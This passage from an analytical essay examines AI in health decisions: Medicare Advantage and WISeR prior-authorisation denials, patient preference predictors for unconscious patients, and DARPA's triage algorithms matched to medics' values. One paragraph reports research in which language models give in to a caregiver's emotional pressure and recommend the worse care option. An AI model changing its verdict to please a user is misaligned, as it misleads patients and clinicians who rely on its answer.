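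A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. In Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, says that some denials result from missing documents. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, suggests another reason. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore find it cheaper to grant them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for skilled nursing, which would fit such a policy. This explanation does little to justify the denials, since a company that reverses almost every denial on appeal is relying on most people not to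 appeal. KFF also reports that a denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

An auditor could estimate *u* by drawing 200 of the unappealed refusals at random and giving the files to clinicians who know neither the original decision nor the forecast. If the clinicians would have approved 60, the estimate of *u* is 30%, and the error rate for all refusals is about 42%, with a margin of roughly five points either way. Reading each file twice, first as the insurer had it and then with the complete medical record, would separate refusals caused by careless decisions from those caused by missing paperwork. The auditor should also sample approvals, because an insurer can avoid wrongful refusals by paying for stays that patients don't need.

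Insurers object that even the inspector general's data are out of date. An industry group told MedCity News (2026) that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That would reduce the number of refusals, but it doesn't show whether the remaining refusals are sounder.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The complaint in the Cigna case is that doctors hardly reviewed the claims they denied. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer had signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. The system, called PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with the procedures that Cigna covered for it, and doctors denied the mismatched claims without opening the patients' files. Although a denial could still leave patients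 with the bill, Cigna said that no one went without care, because it used the system to check billing codes for common, low-cost procedures after patients had received them.

Nobody can assess medical need in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no protection against the system's errors. UnitedHealth's employees, by contrast, reportedly knew their patients' circumstances but had a target that discouraged them from acting on that knowledge. Teaching either group about automation bias would probably change little, because employers had set the doctors' speed and, allegedly, the UnitedHealth employees' target. The same was true of the officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds.

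Reading each of 300,000 claims carefully, at five minutes a claim, would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna could argue that this is too expensive for small claims, but it could instead pay those claims, or send an automated query about the billing code without presenting it as a doctor's judgement.

### Rules on individual circumstances

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage from January 2024. Insurers may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that care is medically necessary. They may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a February 2024 memo, CMS added that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but must base decisions about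 medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances.

California went further with SB 1120, a law that took effect in January 2025. State-regulated insurers may not let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. The tool must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances rather than rely solely on group data. Because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, SB 1120 would do little for a patient like Lokken.

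It is hard to say when a decision rests on individual circumstances. nH Predict uses facts about the patient to find similar patients, so an insurer could claim that every forecast rests on them. But the forecast may leave out that a patient lives alone on the third floor, which could decide whether she can go home on day 17. A stricter test would require reviewers to record which facts about the patient justify ending care, and to show that they considered what the patient's doctor wrote. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should stop a forecast from influencing the reviewer. CMS had also declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in a decision, saying that the benefit did not justify the effort.

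The inspector general's figures come from the sixth month after the CMS rule took effect. naviHealth refused 14% of nursing admissions, and insurers reversed nearly all the refusals that patients appealed, so the rule had evidently not yet fixed the initial coverage decisions.

### WISeR: prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI to review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine for back pain. A licensed clinician must make any final decision to refuse a request.

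CMS has a reasonable case for intervening. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Medicare's spending on one of the targeted products, skin substitutes, rose by nearly 700% in two years. Approving a useless procedure also exposes the patient to its risks. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the pilot, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

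The first results show that patients received less of the targeted care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services not yet subject to prior authorisation showed no significant change, which suggests that the pilot caused the fall. But no state introduced prior authorisation without AI, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of prior authorisation itself.

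Refusals may account for only part of the decline. Some doctors may have stopped asking, and some patients may have given up, who would not appear in a count of refusals or appeals. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, told CBS News that he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection, then skipped another appointment that was only for filling in a form.

The way the companies are paid makes this more worrying. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims, but will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, the companies keep up to 25% of the savings, and CMS's actuary warned that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

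Whether the penalties offset that incentive depends on their size. Let *f* be the company's fee for a denial, *q* the chance that a patient gets a wrongful denial reversed, and *P* the penalty for a reversal. If the company loses its fee on reversal, a wrongful denial costs it money on average only if

*P* > *f*(1−*q*)/*q*

If patients contested and won as often as in the inspector general's nursing data, *q* would be about 17%, and the penalty would have to be almost five times the fee. For a $1,000 service and a 25% share, the penalty would be about $1,200. CMS has not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot check whether the penalties are that large. The formula also assumes that a company cares only about money, but a firm that wants more government work has some reason to be careful.

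Several companies performed badly at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,800 pages of records. The records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies to explain problems or submit plans to correct them. CMS cited delays, technical failures and poor communication. The group argues that a human in the loop is probably not enough to protect patients, and other critics say that busy clinicians will defer to the software. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals. Yet HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports official and company estimates that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. That figure cannot show whether the clinicians who handled the other requests were right, too strict or too deferential to the software.

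More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December 2026, but CMS reportedly plans to extend it to cancer care and MRI scans. Before doing so, it could ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals, approvals and abandoned requests. To account for patients whose doctors never requested approval, it could also compare pain, mobility and later hospital visits among patients in the six states with those of similar patients elsewhere.

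## Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Doctors who treat an unconscious patient have to work out how much care she would want. Most people have never written an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Doctors therefore usually ask a relative, whom ethicists call the surrogate. In many countries the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if he would prefer something else or thinks another choice would be better for her. This standard is called substituted judgement.

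Relatives often misjudge which treatments a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, which put 151 imaginary scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want, and surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse. Discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists a 1994 study in which it did. Relatives may err partly because they cannot fully set aside their own wishes, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*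 found.

Relatives can also predict accurately while knowing little about what the patient wants. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke and no treatment. Their surrogates predicted 96% of the choices correctly. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing that every patient wanted it would have been slightly more accurate.

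### From similar people to the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and relatives were right in 78.4%. Both figures were probably this high because the scenarios were easier than most in the review.

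In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they proposed large surveys that would record people's general values, the treatments they would want in various illnesses, and characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate the probability that an unconscious patient would want a treatment.

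*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version for patients whose wishes differ from those of similar people. It describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The original predictor might show that most similar women would refuse further feeding. The personalised predictor, or P4, would use her own words and might predict that she would want it to continue.

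Its inputs could include S's emails, social media activity, past treatment decisions and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with her doctors. While she was well, she could also have filled in questionnaires or chosen between imaginary treatments on a phone app. If she had done neither, people close to her could answer questions about her. Developers would then fine-tune a language model, continuing its training on this data so that its answers reflect her views. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training on the records more times.

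The P4 would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be about both. Her doctors and family would consult it about the decision they faced and weigh its prediction with other evidence. Earp and colleagues want its use to be voluntary wherever possible and, at least at first, to leave legal authority with whoever already holds it.

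### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet completed a detailed prototype of the P4. Others have tested simpler systems. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences.

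In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 the answers to a few sample questions about treatment choices and asked it to predict further choices. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to describe their values to a system built on GPT-4o. The participants then decided whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios and saw the system's recommendation after each choice.

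| Test | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Up to 70.6% | About 65% if a model predicted CPR for everyone |
| Cheng | About 70% | 53% when GPT-4 saw only five sample choices |
| Sim and colleagues | 75% | 71% for a rule that ignored personal values |

All three Swiss models did better than the participants' partners. However, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found in *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* that 65.2% of respondents in the 2019–20 round of the same survey series wanted CPR. Always predicting "yes" would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, and personal information seems to have added only about five percentage points to that, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

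Sim and colleagues report a much higher figure, 86.7% agreement, which the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites to describe its own project. But participants judged whether the system's recommendation reflected what they wanted after reading it and the reasons for it. The system matched their original choice in 56 of 75 decisions, or 75%. It recommended the opposite in the other 19, and in nine of these participants then said that it reflected what they wanted. A rule that recommended CPR in the two scenarios with a better outlook and advised against it in the other three would have matched the original choice in 53 decisions.

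In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also cite language models built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, and suggest that a P4 with 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives. But the 85% in the interview study means that the models matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have predicted 68% of answers correctly, the same as the relatives' average. The survey was also about social attitudes, not life support.

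### What counts as the right answer

Each of these tests uses a person's stated choice as the correct answer, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what she wants. If doctors withdraw treatment and she dies, she can never confirm the prediction. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before it.

A stated choice can also rest on a false belief. Only 9.3% of respondents in the study by Meier and colleagues correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to hospital discharge after receiving CPR outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A model that predicts such a person would want CPR may be predicting a choice based on that overestimate.

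Earp and colleagues accept that a P4 should predict the treatment that best fits a patient's values, even if she would have chosen otherwise. For example, doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug just because the patient used to refuse injections out of a morbid fear of needles. But the usual test would count the P4 as wrong whenever it disregarded such a fear. Researchers would need a different standard, such as what people choose after hearing the odds explained and having time to reconsider.

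Wishes also change. Nine of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues revised at least one of their stated preferences within a single session. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes research in which most seriously ill patients rated needing a feeding tube to live as equal to or worse than death. Someone who has never lived with a feeding tube has to imagine it, and may find it more or less bearable than she expected. Suppose a woman wrote at 40 that she would never accept a ventilator but agreed to one at 60 after years of lung disease. A P4 that gave every message equal weight could predict that she would refuse one, simply because she had written more when she was younger. Under substituted judgement, the wishes she held when she last had capacity should count, so developers need to date the evidence and test whether the P4's predictions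 change when a patient's wishes do.

Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare predictions from older data with what these people say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after regaining it. This would test the P4 on more realistic choices, but it could not show what a patient would have said while unconscious.

### Whether a fallible machine is good enough

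In 2024 Earp and colleagues argued that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Relatives are a fair benchmark, since demanding certainty from software while accepting 68% accuracy from families could mean honouring fewer patients' wishes. Critics reply that a small gain may not justify the cost and the risk to privacy, and that a tool meant to settle family disputes must clearly outperform the family.

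A calculation supports the second objection. Suppose relatives are right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in about 57% of cases, and their shared answer is then right 83% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 52% of the time. The predictor could therefore reassure a family that already agrees with it, but it would be little better than a coin toss for resolving a dispute. It would help most where a patient has no relatives and the alternative is a stranger's guess.

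Some philosophers object that even an accurate prediction does not respect a patient's autonomy, because she has not made the decision. The objection is strongest against the original predictor, which might refuse treatment for S because other women would. The P4 draws on her own words, and Earp and colleagues add that relatives do not have to understand why a patient held her views, as long as they report them correctly. This answers the charge that a machine cannot appreciate reasons, but a prediction from her emails is still not a choice she made. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to help judge a patient's best interests, so nobody has to treat them as her decision.

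*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a more practical difficulty. If S's emails contain good evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them directly, with more context than a model's summary preserves. If they contain none, the P4 may produce a plausible answer based on what people in general want. The first half of the argument is weaker when the evidence is one message in 20 years of correspondence, because people may not find it without software. But that is a reason for a search tool that shows them the message, which doesn't require a model to predict what S would want.

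A patient could also use a P4 while she is still well to draft an advance directive, then correct and sign it. The directive would be her own decision unless she simply accepted the draft, which the nine reversals in the study by Sim and colleagues suggest she might do.

### Families and minorities

Deciding whether a relative should live is often very distressing. A prediction might relieve families of the feeling that everything depends on them, but it might also make them feel they must prove the software wrong. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea of using predictions. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use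 predictions to deny expensive care.

Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to consult the P4 and that those who use it should receive counselling about what its output means. But declining offers little protection if the doctor has already seen the prediction. Interviews about a hypothetical tool also cannot show how much relatives would defer to a real one. If people can adopt a recommendation that contradicts a choice they have just made about their own lives, a relative who is unsure of someone else's wishes may be even easier to sway.

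A language model might change its verdict under pressure from a relative, as well as with the wording of a question. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes tests for this, in which a caregiver asks a model for the worse of two care options while the patient's details stay the same. In some versions the caregiver also expresses fear or guilt, or appeals to beliefs about what responsible care requires. If such pressure changed a P4's answer, the P4 could present a husband's view as his wife's. Doctors could guard against this by asking the P4 a fixed question and recording its answer before anyone disputes it.

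The errors may also affect some groups of patients more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias in a substantial proportion of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to expose it.

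Better average accuracy would not solve this problem. Suppose that 80% of a majority group of 900 patients would refuse a feeding tube, but only 30% of a minority group of 100 would. A predictor that always answered "refuse" would be right for 750 of the 1,000 patients, or 75%. If relatives were right 68% of the time in both groups, the predictor would be more accurate overall but right for only 30% of the minority.

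The P4 partly addresses this, because it would predict a patient's wishes from her own words instead of her group's average. But if she has written little, its predictions may reflect the views most common in the model's original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that testing and better fine-tuning can address. The tests would need to compare how well the P4 and relatives predict patients' wishes separately for each group, including patients who leave few written records.

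### When the husband and the predictor disagree

Suppose a P4 gives an 80% probability that S would want tube feeding to continue, while her husband says that she would refuse it. If the 80% is calibrated, the odds are 4 to 1 for continuing. Suppose also that the husband would be right 68% of the time whichever she wanted, and that his errors are independent of the P4's. He is then about 2.1 times as likely to say this if she would refuse feeding as if she would want it. Dividing 4 by 2.1 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, so the probability that she would want feeding falls from 80% to 65%.

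The P4's confidence should affect the result only as far as tests support it. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), GPT-4 rated its confidence in its predictions about individual patients at about 76 to 79 out of 100, but the researchers say its calibration needs further work. If this P4 is right only 65% of the time when it states 80%, the combined probability is 47%, and the prediction no longer favours continuing.

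The husband's reasons can matter more than the average accuracy of relatives. He may remember that S visited an aunt on a feeding tube and said afterwards that she would never want to live like that. If the P4 had no record of this, and a woman who would refuse treatment is ten times as likely to say it as one who would accept, the probability that S would accept falls from 80% to 29%. Her doctors should ask her parents whether they heard anything similar. They should also ask what the P4's prediction is based on. If it is based on a single email, they can read the email, but should not count the email and the prediction as separate evidence.

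A high percentage does not mean that S would have felt strongly, since a model can assign a high probability to a weak preference. It also doesn't measure which error is worse. At 29%, withdrawing feeding does less expected harm only if wrongly letting her die is less than about 2.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive. She has been in this state for six months, and her doctors can still withdraw feeding later, so they have time to look for more evidence.

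The P4's confidence also does not change who has the legal right to decide. If the patient's husband has that right and disagrees with the prediction, the doctors have good reason to ask him why, but they are not entitled to overrule him.

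## DARPA's triage programme: AI matched to a decision-maker's values

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is paying for algorithms that copy a medic's values, whereas a patient preference predictor would copy the patient's. Its programme In the Moment, which began in 2022, concerns triage, in which medics short of staff, supplies or ambulance places decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics can disagree about such choices even when they agree on the facts, so developers have no agreed set of correct answers for training or testing an algorithm.

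DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the agency took its approach from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends on a scan, so researchers treat an algorithm's outline as comparable to a human's if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA wanted to compare triage decisions in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a surgeon could later find the organ's actual edge, but there is no similar way to check how much a patient's conduct should count.

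*DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme focuses on human characteristics such as risk tolerance and rule following, whereas AI researchers often treat a low error rate as the reason to trust a system. The programme's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that shares their characteristics.

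### How an algorithm acquires a profile

Researchers start by choosing decision-maker attributes, the traits that lead experts to decide differently. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, took six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios in which someone who scores high on an attribute would choose differently from someone who scores low.

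| Attribute | What a high scorer does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers predictable outcomes, even at some cost to the expected result | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
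| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even by withholding care from some | 21 |

The next steps are to measure the attributes in a trusted person through her choices in such scenarios, steer an algorithm to match her profile, and ask people whether they would delegate decisions to it.

In one scenario, the only emergency medical technician in a rural community has just loaded a wounded man into the ambulance. Her partner tells her that the man is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is inside with equally serious injuries. The ambulance has room for one patient. Someone who values continuing care will keep the robber aboard, while someone who cares more about merit has a reason to unload him and take the clerk.

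*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from the DARPA contractor Kitware, describes how the company uses a person's profile to choose between options. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple program picks the option whose ratings are closest to the profile. Suppose the model rates staying with the robber at 0.9 for continuing care and 0.1 for merit, and switching to the clerk at 0.1 for continuing care and 0.9 for merit. The table shows the total difference between each option's ratings and the profiles of three invented medics.

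| Medic | Continuing care | Merit | Distance from keeping the robber | Distance from switching to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A's algorithm gives the ambulance to the robber, and B's gives it to the clerk. C cares strongly about both values, and her profile does not show which should take priority when they conflict. Kitware has added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to a scenario. For a medic like C, that prediction would determine who gets the ambulance, so it needs testing as carefully as the profile.

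### How closely language models follow a profile

Hu and colleagues used an earlier method that described the desired attribute in the model's instructions. They tested four open models at the high and low ends of each attribute and counted how often each model chose the matching option. A model unaffected by the instructions would average 50% across the two ends, because every answer that matches one end fails to match the other.

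| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 78% | 85% |

These figures average the scores for the high and low ends. Even the best model departed from the requested profile in about one case in seven, although Hu and colleagues designed the scenarios to have obvious labels. The scores also give each attribute equal weight, so each of the three protocol scenarios counts seven times as much as each of the 21 utilitarianism scenarios. All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

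In the repeated sampling, the researchers collected five responses to the desired instruction and five to its opposite, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the target is fairness. Of the five responses to the fair instruction, two choose patient X and three choose patient Y, while all five responses to the unfair instruction choose Y. X wins with a score of 2 to Y's −2. The subtraction corrects for a model's tendency to choose Y whatever its instructions. It worked much better than collecting more responses to the desired instruction alone, which did not improve the scores.

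But the explanation a user sees is one response picked at random from those that support the winning choice. In this example, the user would read a fluent argument for X and not learn that the model usually chose Y when told to be fair. Showing her the votes would give her a better reason for caution than the argument does.

The labels are open to dispute. In another scenario, six casualties arrive and the medic has one inexperienced colleague. The medic can treat three patients himself, with a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the colleague, with a low chance. Or the two can treat everyone together, giving all six a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the split as high risk aversion. If the chances are 90% and 10% in the split and 50% otherwise, both plans save three people on average, and the split is less risky in the sense that the number of survivors varies less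 (a standard deviation of about 0.7 against 1.2, if the patients' outcomes are independent). Yet a cautious medic might refuse the split because it leaves three people with almost no chance. The test would score him as a risk-taker, and his algorithm might then choose riskier options on his behalf in other cases.

### Whether medics would delegate

The programme's evaluation team has since tested the idea on military medical staff. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for 64 of them. The four attributes were merit, affiliation (favouring one's own military unit), concern for personal safety, and readiness to search for more casualties instead of staying with current ones.

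The team measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by an AI matched to them, a baseline AI with no profile, and an AI with a very different profile. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The matched AI also followed profiles significantly better than the baseline, including four-attribute profiles from real participants, and this held for more than one language model.

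Similarity had a much weaker relationship with how much participants said they trusted each AI. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.23, so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because a small but consistent preference can decide most choices between two options. A medic who rates her trust in one AI at 3.2 out of 5 and in the other at 3.0 will probably pick the first, even if she doesn't trust either very much.

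A smaller part of the programme shows that people can trust an AI more when it agrees with them, without knowing whether it is any good. For *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. When the AI agreed with a participant's choice, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by 87%, enough to raise a 50% chance of a high rating to about 65%. Explanations had the most effect when the AI already agreed with the participant, so the researchers concluded that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it.

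This result is evidence against Smith and colleagues' view that agreement is a key to well-calibrated trust. An untrained person's guess about a casualty is weak evidence about the right treatment, so an AI's agreement with that guess is weak evidence of the AI's reliability.

Britain has run a similar trial. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes tests in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. The researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI played a lead medic who either shared or lacked those attributes, and participants decided whether to delegate to that medic. The attributes included how much weight to give the length and quality of a patient's remaining life, neither of which is among McVay's four. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

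### What a choice to delegate measures

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let participants decline to use any of the algorithms, which a forced choice between two does not allow. They measured the values of 121 people and offered them three chatbots for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The first chatbot recommended what the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second made the same recommendation but gave different reasons. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite decision.

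When participants chose a chatbot for advice, they most often picked the one that argued for the opposite decision (40%). They seem to have wanted a chatbot that shared their concerns but would challenge their conclusion. When they considered handing over new tasks, their preference shifted towards the chatbot that matched both their decision and their reasons, which supports DARPA's hypothesis. But the share who wanted no chatbot rose from 12% for advice to 38% for having one act on their behalf. If 38% of medics likewise refused to delegate to any AI and 85% of the rest chose the matched one, only about 53% would delegate to it. The figure for triage under fire could be much higher or lower.

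Concealing the AI also affects what these studies measure. DARPA planned to show triage professionals decisions by algorithms and a human without saying which were which, and Dstl waited until after the exercise to tell participants that they had been dealing with an AI. People tend to trust a moral adviser less when they know it is artificial, so concealment helps isolate the effect of similar values. But it makes the results a poor predictor of what a medic will do in the field, where she will know that she is handing casualties to software.

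Stated willingness to delegate also does not show how people delegate in practice. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes logging what users hand over, what they inspect and when they take control back. On that view, a medic who delegates widely but intervenes in time may oversee an algorithm better than one who delegates little and never inspects its work, a difference that a forced choice cannot show.

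### Similar values and shared mistakes

An algorithm that closely resembles a medic cannot be much better than she is on questions that have a right answer, such as which of two casualties will bleed to death first. If she is right in a share *h* of such cases and the algorithm agrees with her in a share *g*, the algorithm's accuracy is at most

*h* + (1−*g*)

Suppose a decision-maker is right 80% of the time. An algorithm that agrees with her in 95% of cases can be right at most 85% of the time. A second algorithm that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes independent of hers, agrees with her in only 74% of two-option cases. If she delegates to the algorithm that agrees with her more often, she will choose the less accurate one.

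The researchers answer that In the Moment concerns decisions without a right answer. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as "AI beyond competence", which suggests that similarity of values should come on top of medical skill. That is reasonable, but a delegation test does not check medical skill. The ambulance scenario states that the robber and the clerk are equally badly hurt. A medic in the field has to assess their injuries herself, and even an algorithm that shares her values perfectly may assess them wrongly. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide* sets the goal of AI that people are willing to trust without being "foolish to do so", and evidence that medics prefer a matched algorithm shows only that they are willing to trust it. An agency would also need to compare the algorithm's medical predictions with what happened to real patients.

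The need is greater if nobody reviews individual decisions. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) reports that Turek, who then ran the programme, expected people to be able to override the systems. Smith and colleagues argue that some emergencies allow only seconds for a decision, so waiting for human approval would lead to deaths. In such cases, the decision to delegate is the main human check. If medics delegate because the algorithm resembles them, that check will not screen out errors they share with it.

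The case for similarity is stronger for the value judgement itself. A medic who delegates to an algorithm that shares her priorities is more likely to get a decision that she understands and can defend to the patient's family. But her choices may express preferences that she would reject on reflection, such as favouring her own unit, and an algorithm trained to match her will copy those too. Hu and colleagues' instruction for low fairness says that the model's reasoning "should reflect your prejudices". A model that follows this instruction gets a higher alignment score, because the score measures how closely the model matches a profile, whether or not anyone should act on that profile. The researchers needed both ends of the scale to test whether models could follow a profile, and they warn that people could misuse the method. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which reuses the six attributes, calls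 the 12 high and low settings "target biases".

### One medic's profile or a common rule

The casualties have more at stake than the medic who delegates to the algorithm, but they do not choose the profile it is matched to. If one ambulance crew uses an algorithm matched to medic A and another uses one matched to medic B, the wounded clerk's chance of reaching hospital depends on which crew happens to arrive.

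For soldiers, the law already limits such differences. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which armed forces treat the wounded. An example in *ALIGN* (2025), which uses the same triage scenarios, shows how a profile could conflict with such a rule. A model without a profile treats a thief first because he has the more serious injuries, but a setting that rewards moral desert pushes the model towards the other patient. Dstl describes its affiliation question as a choice between patients with comparable injuries, where medical need doesn't decide between them. But an army could break that tie by treating whoever arrived first, regardless of unit.

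DARPA answers the demand for a common rule by arguing that fixed values do not suit combat. Turek said at the launch that "one-size-fits-all risk values won't work" because situations change quickly and commanders' intentions differ between operations. This is a good reason to let priorities vary with the situation, but a much weaker reason to let them vary with the medic, since a commander could set one profile for an operation and apply it to every casualty. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, mentions aligning algorithms with groups as well as individuals, which would allow this.

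A defender could add that patients already depend on the values of whoever treats them, and that a written profile is easier to inspect than a medic's unspoken habits. A hospital that found a high score for affiliation could correct it before the next emergency. However, software can also spread one person's habits to many more patients. Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide practitioners treating larger groups of people. If that medic favoured her own unit, an algorithm with the same preference could affect hundreds of patients in a day, while she might affect only a few dozen in her career.

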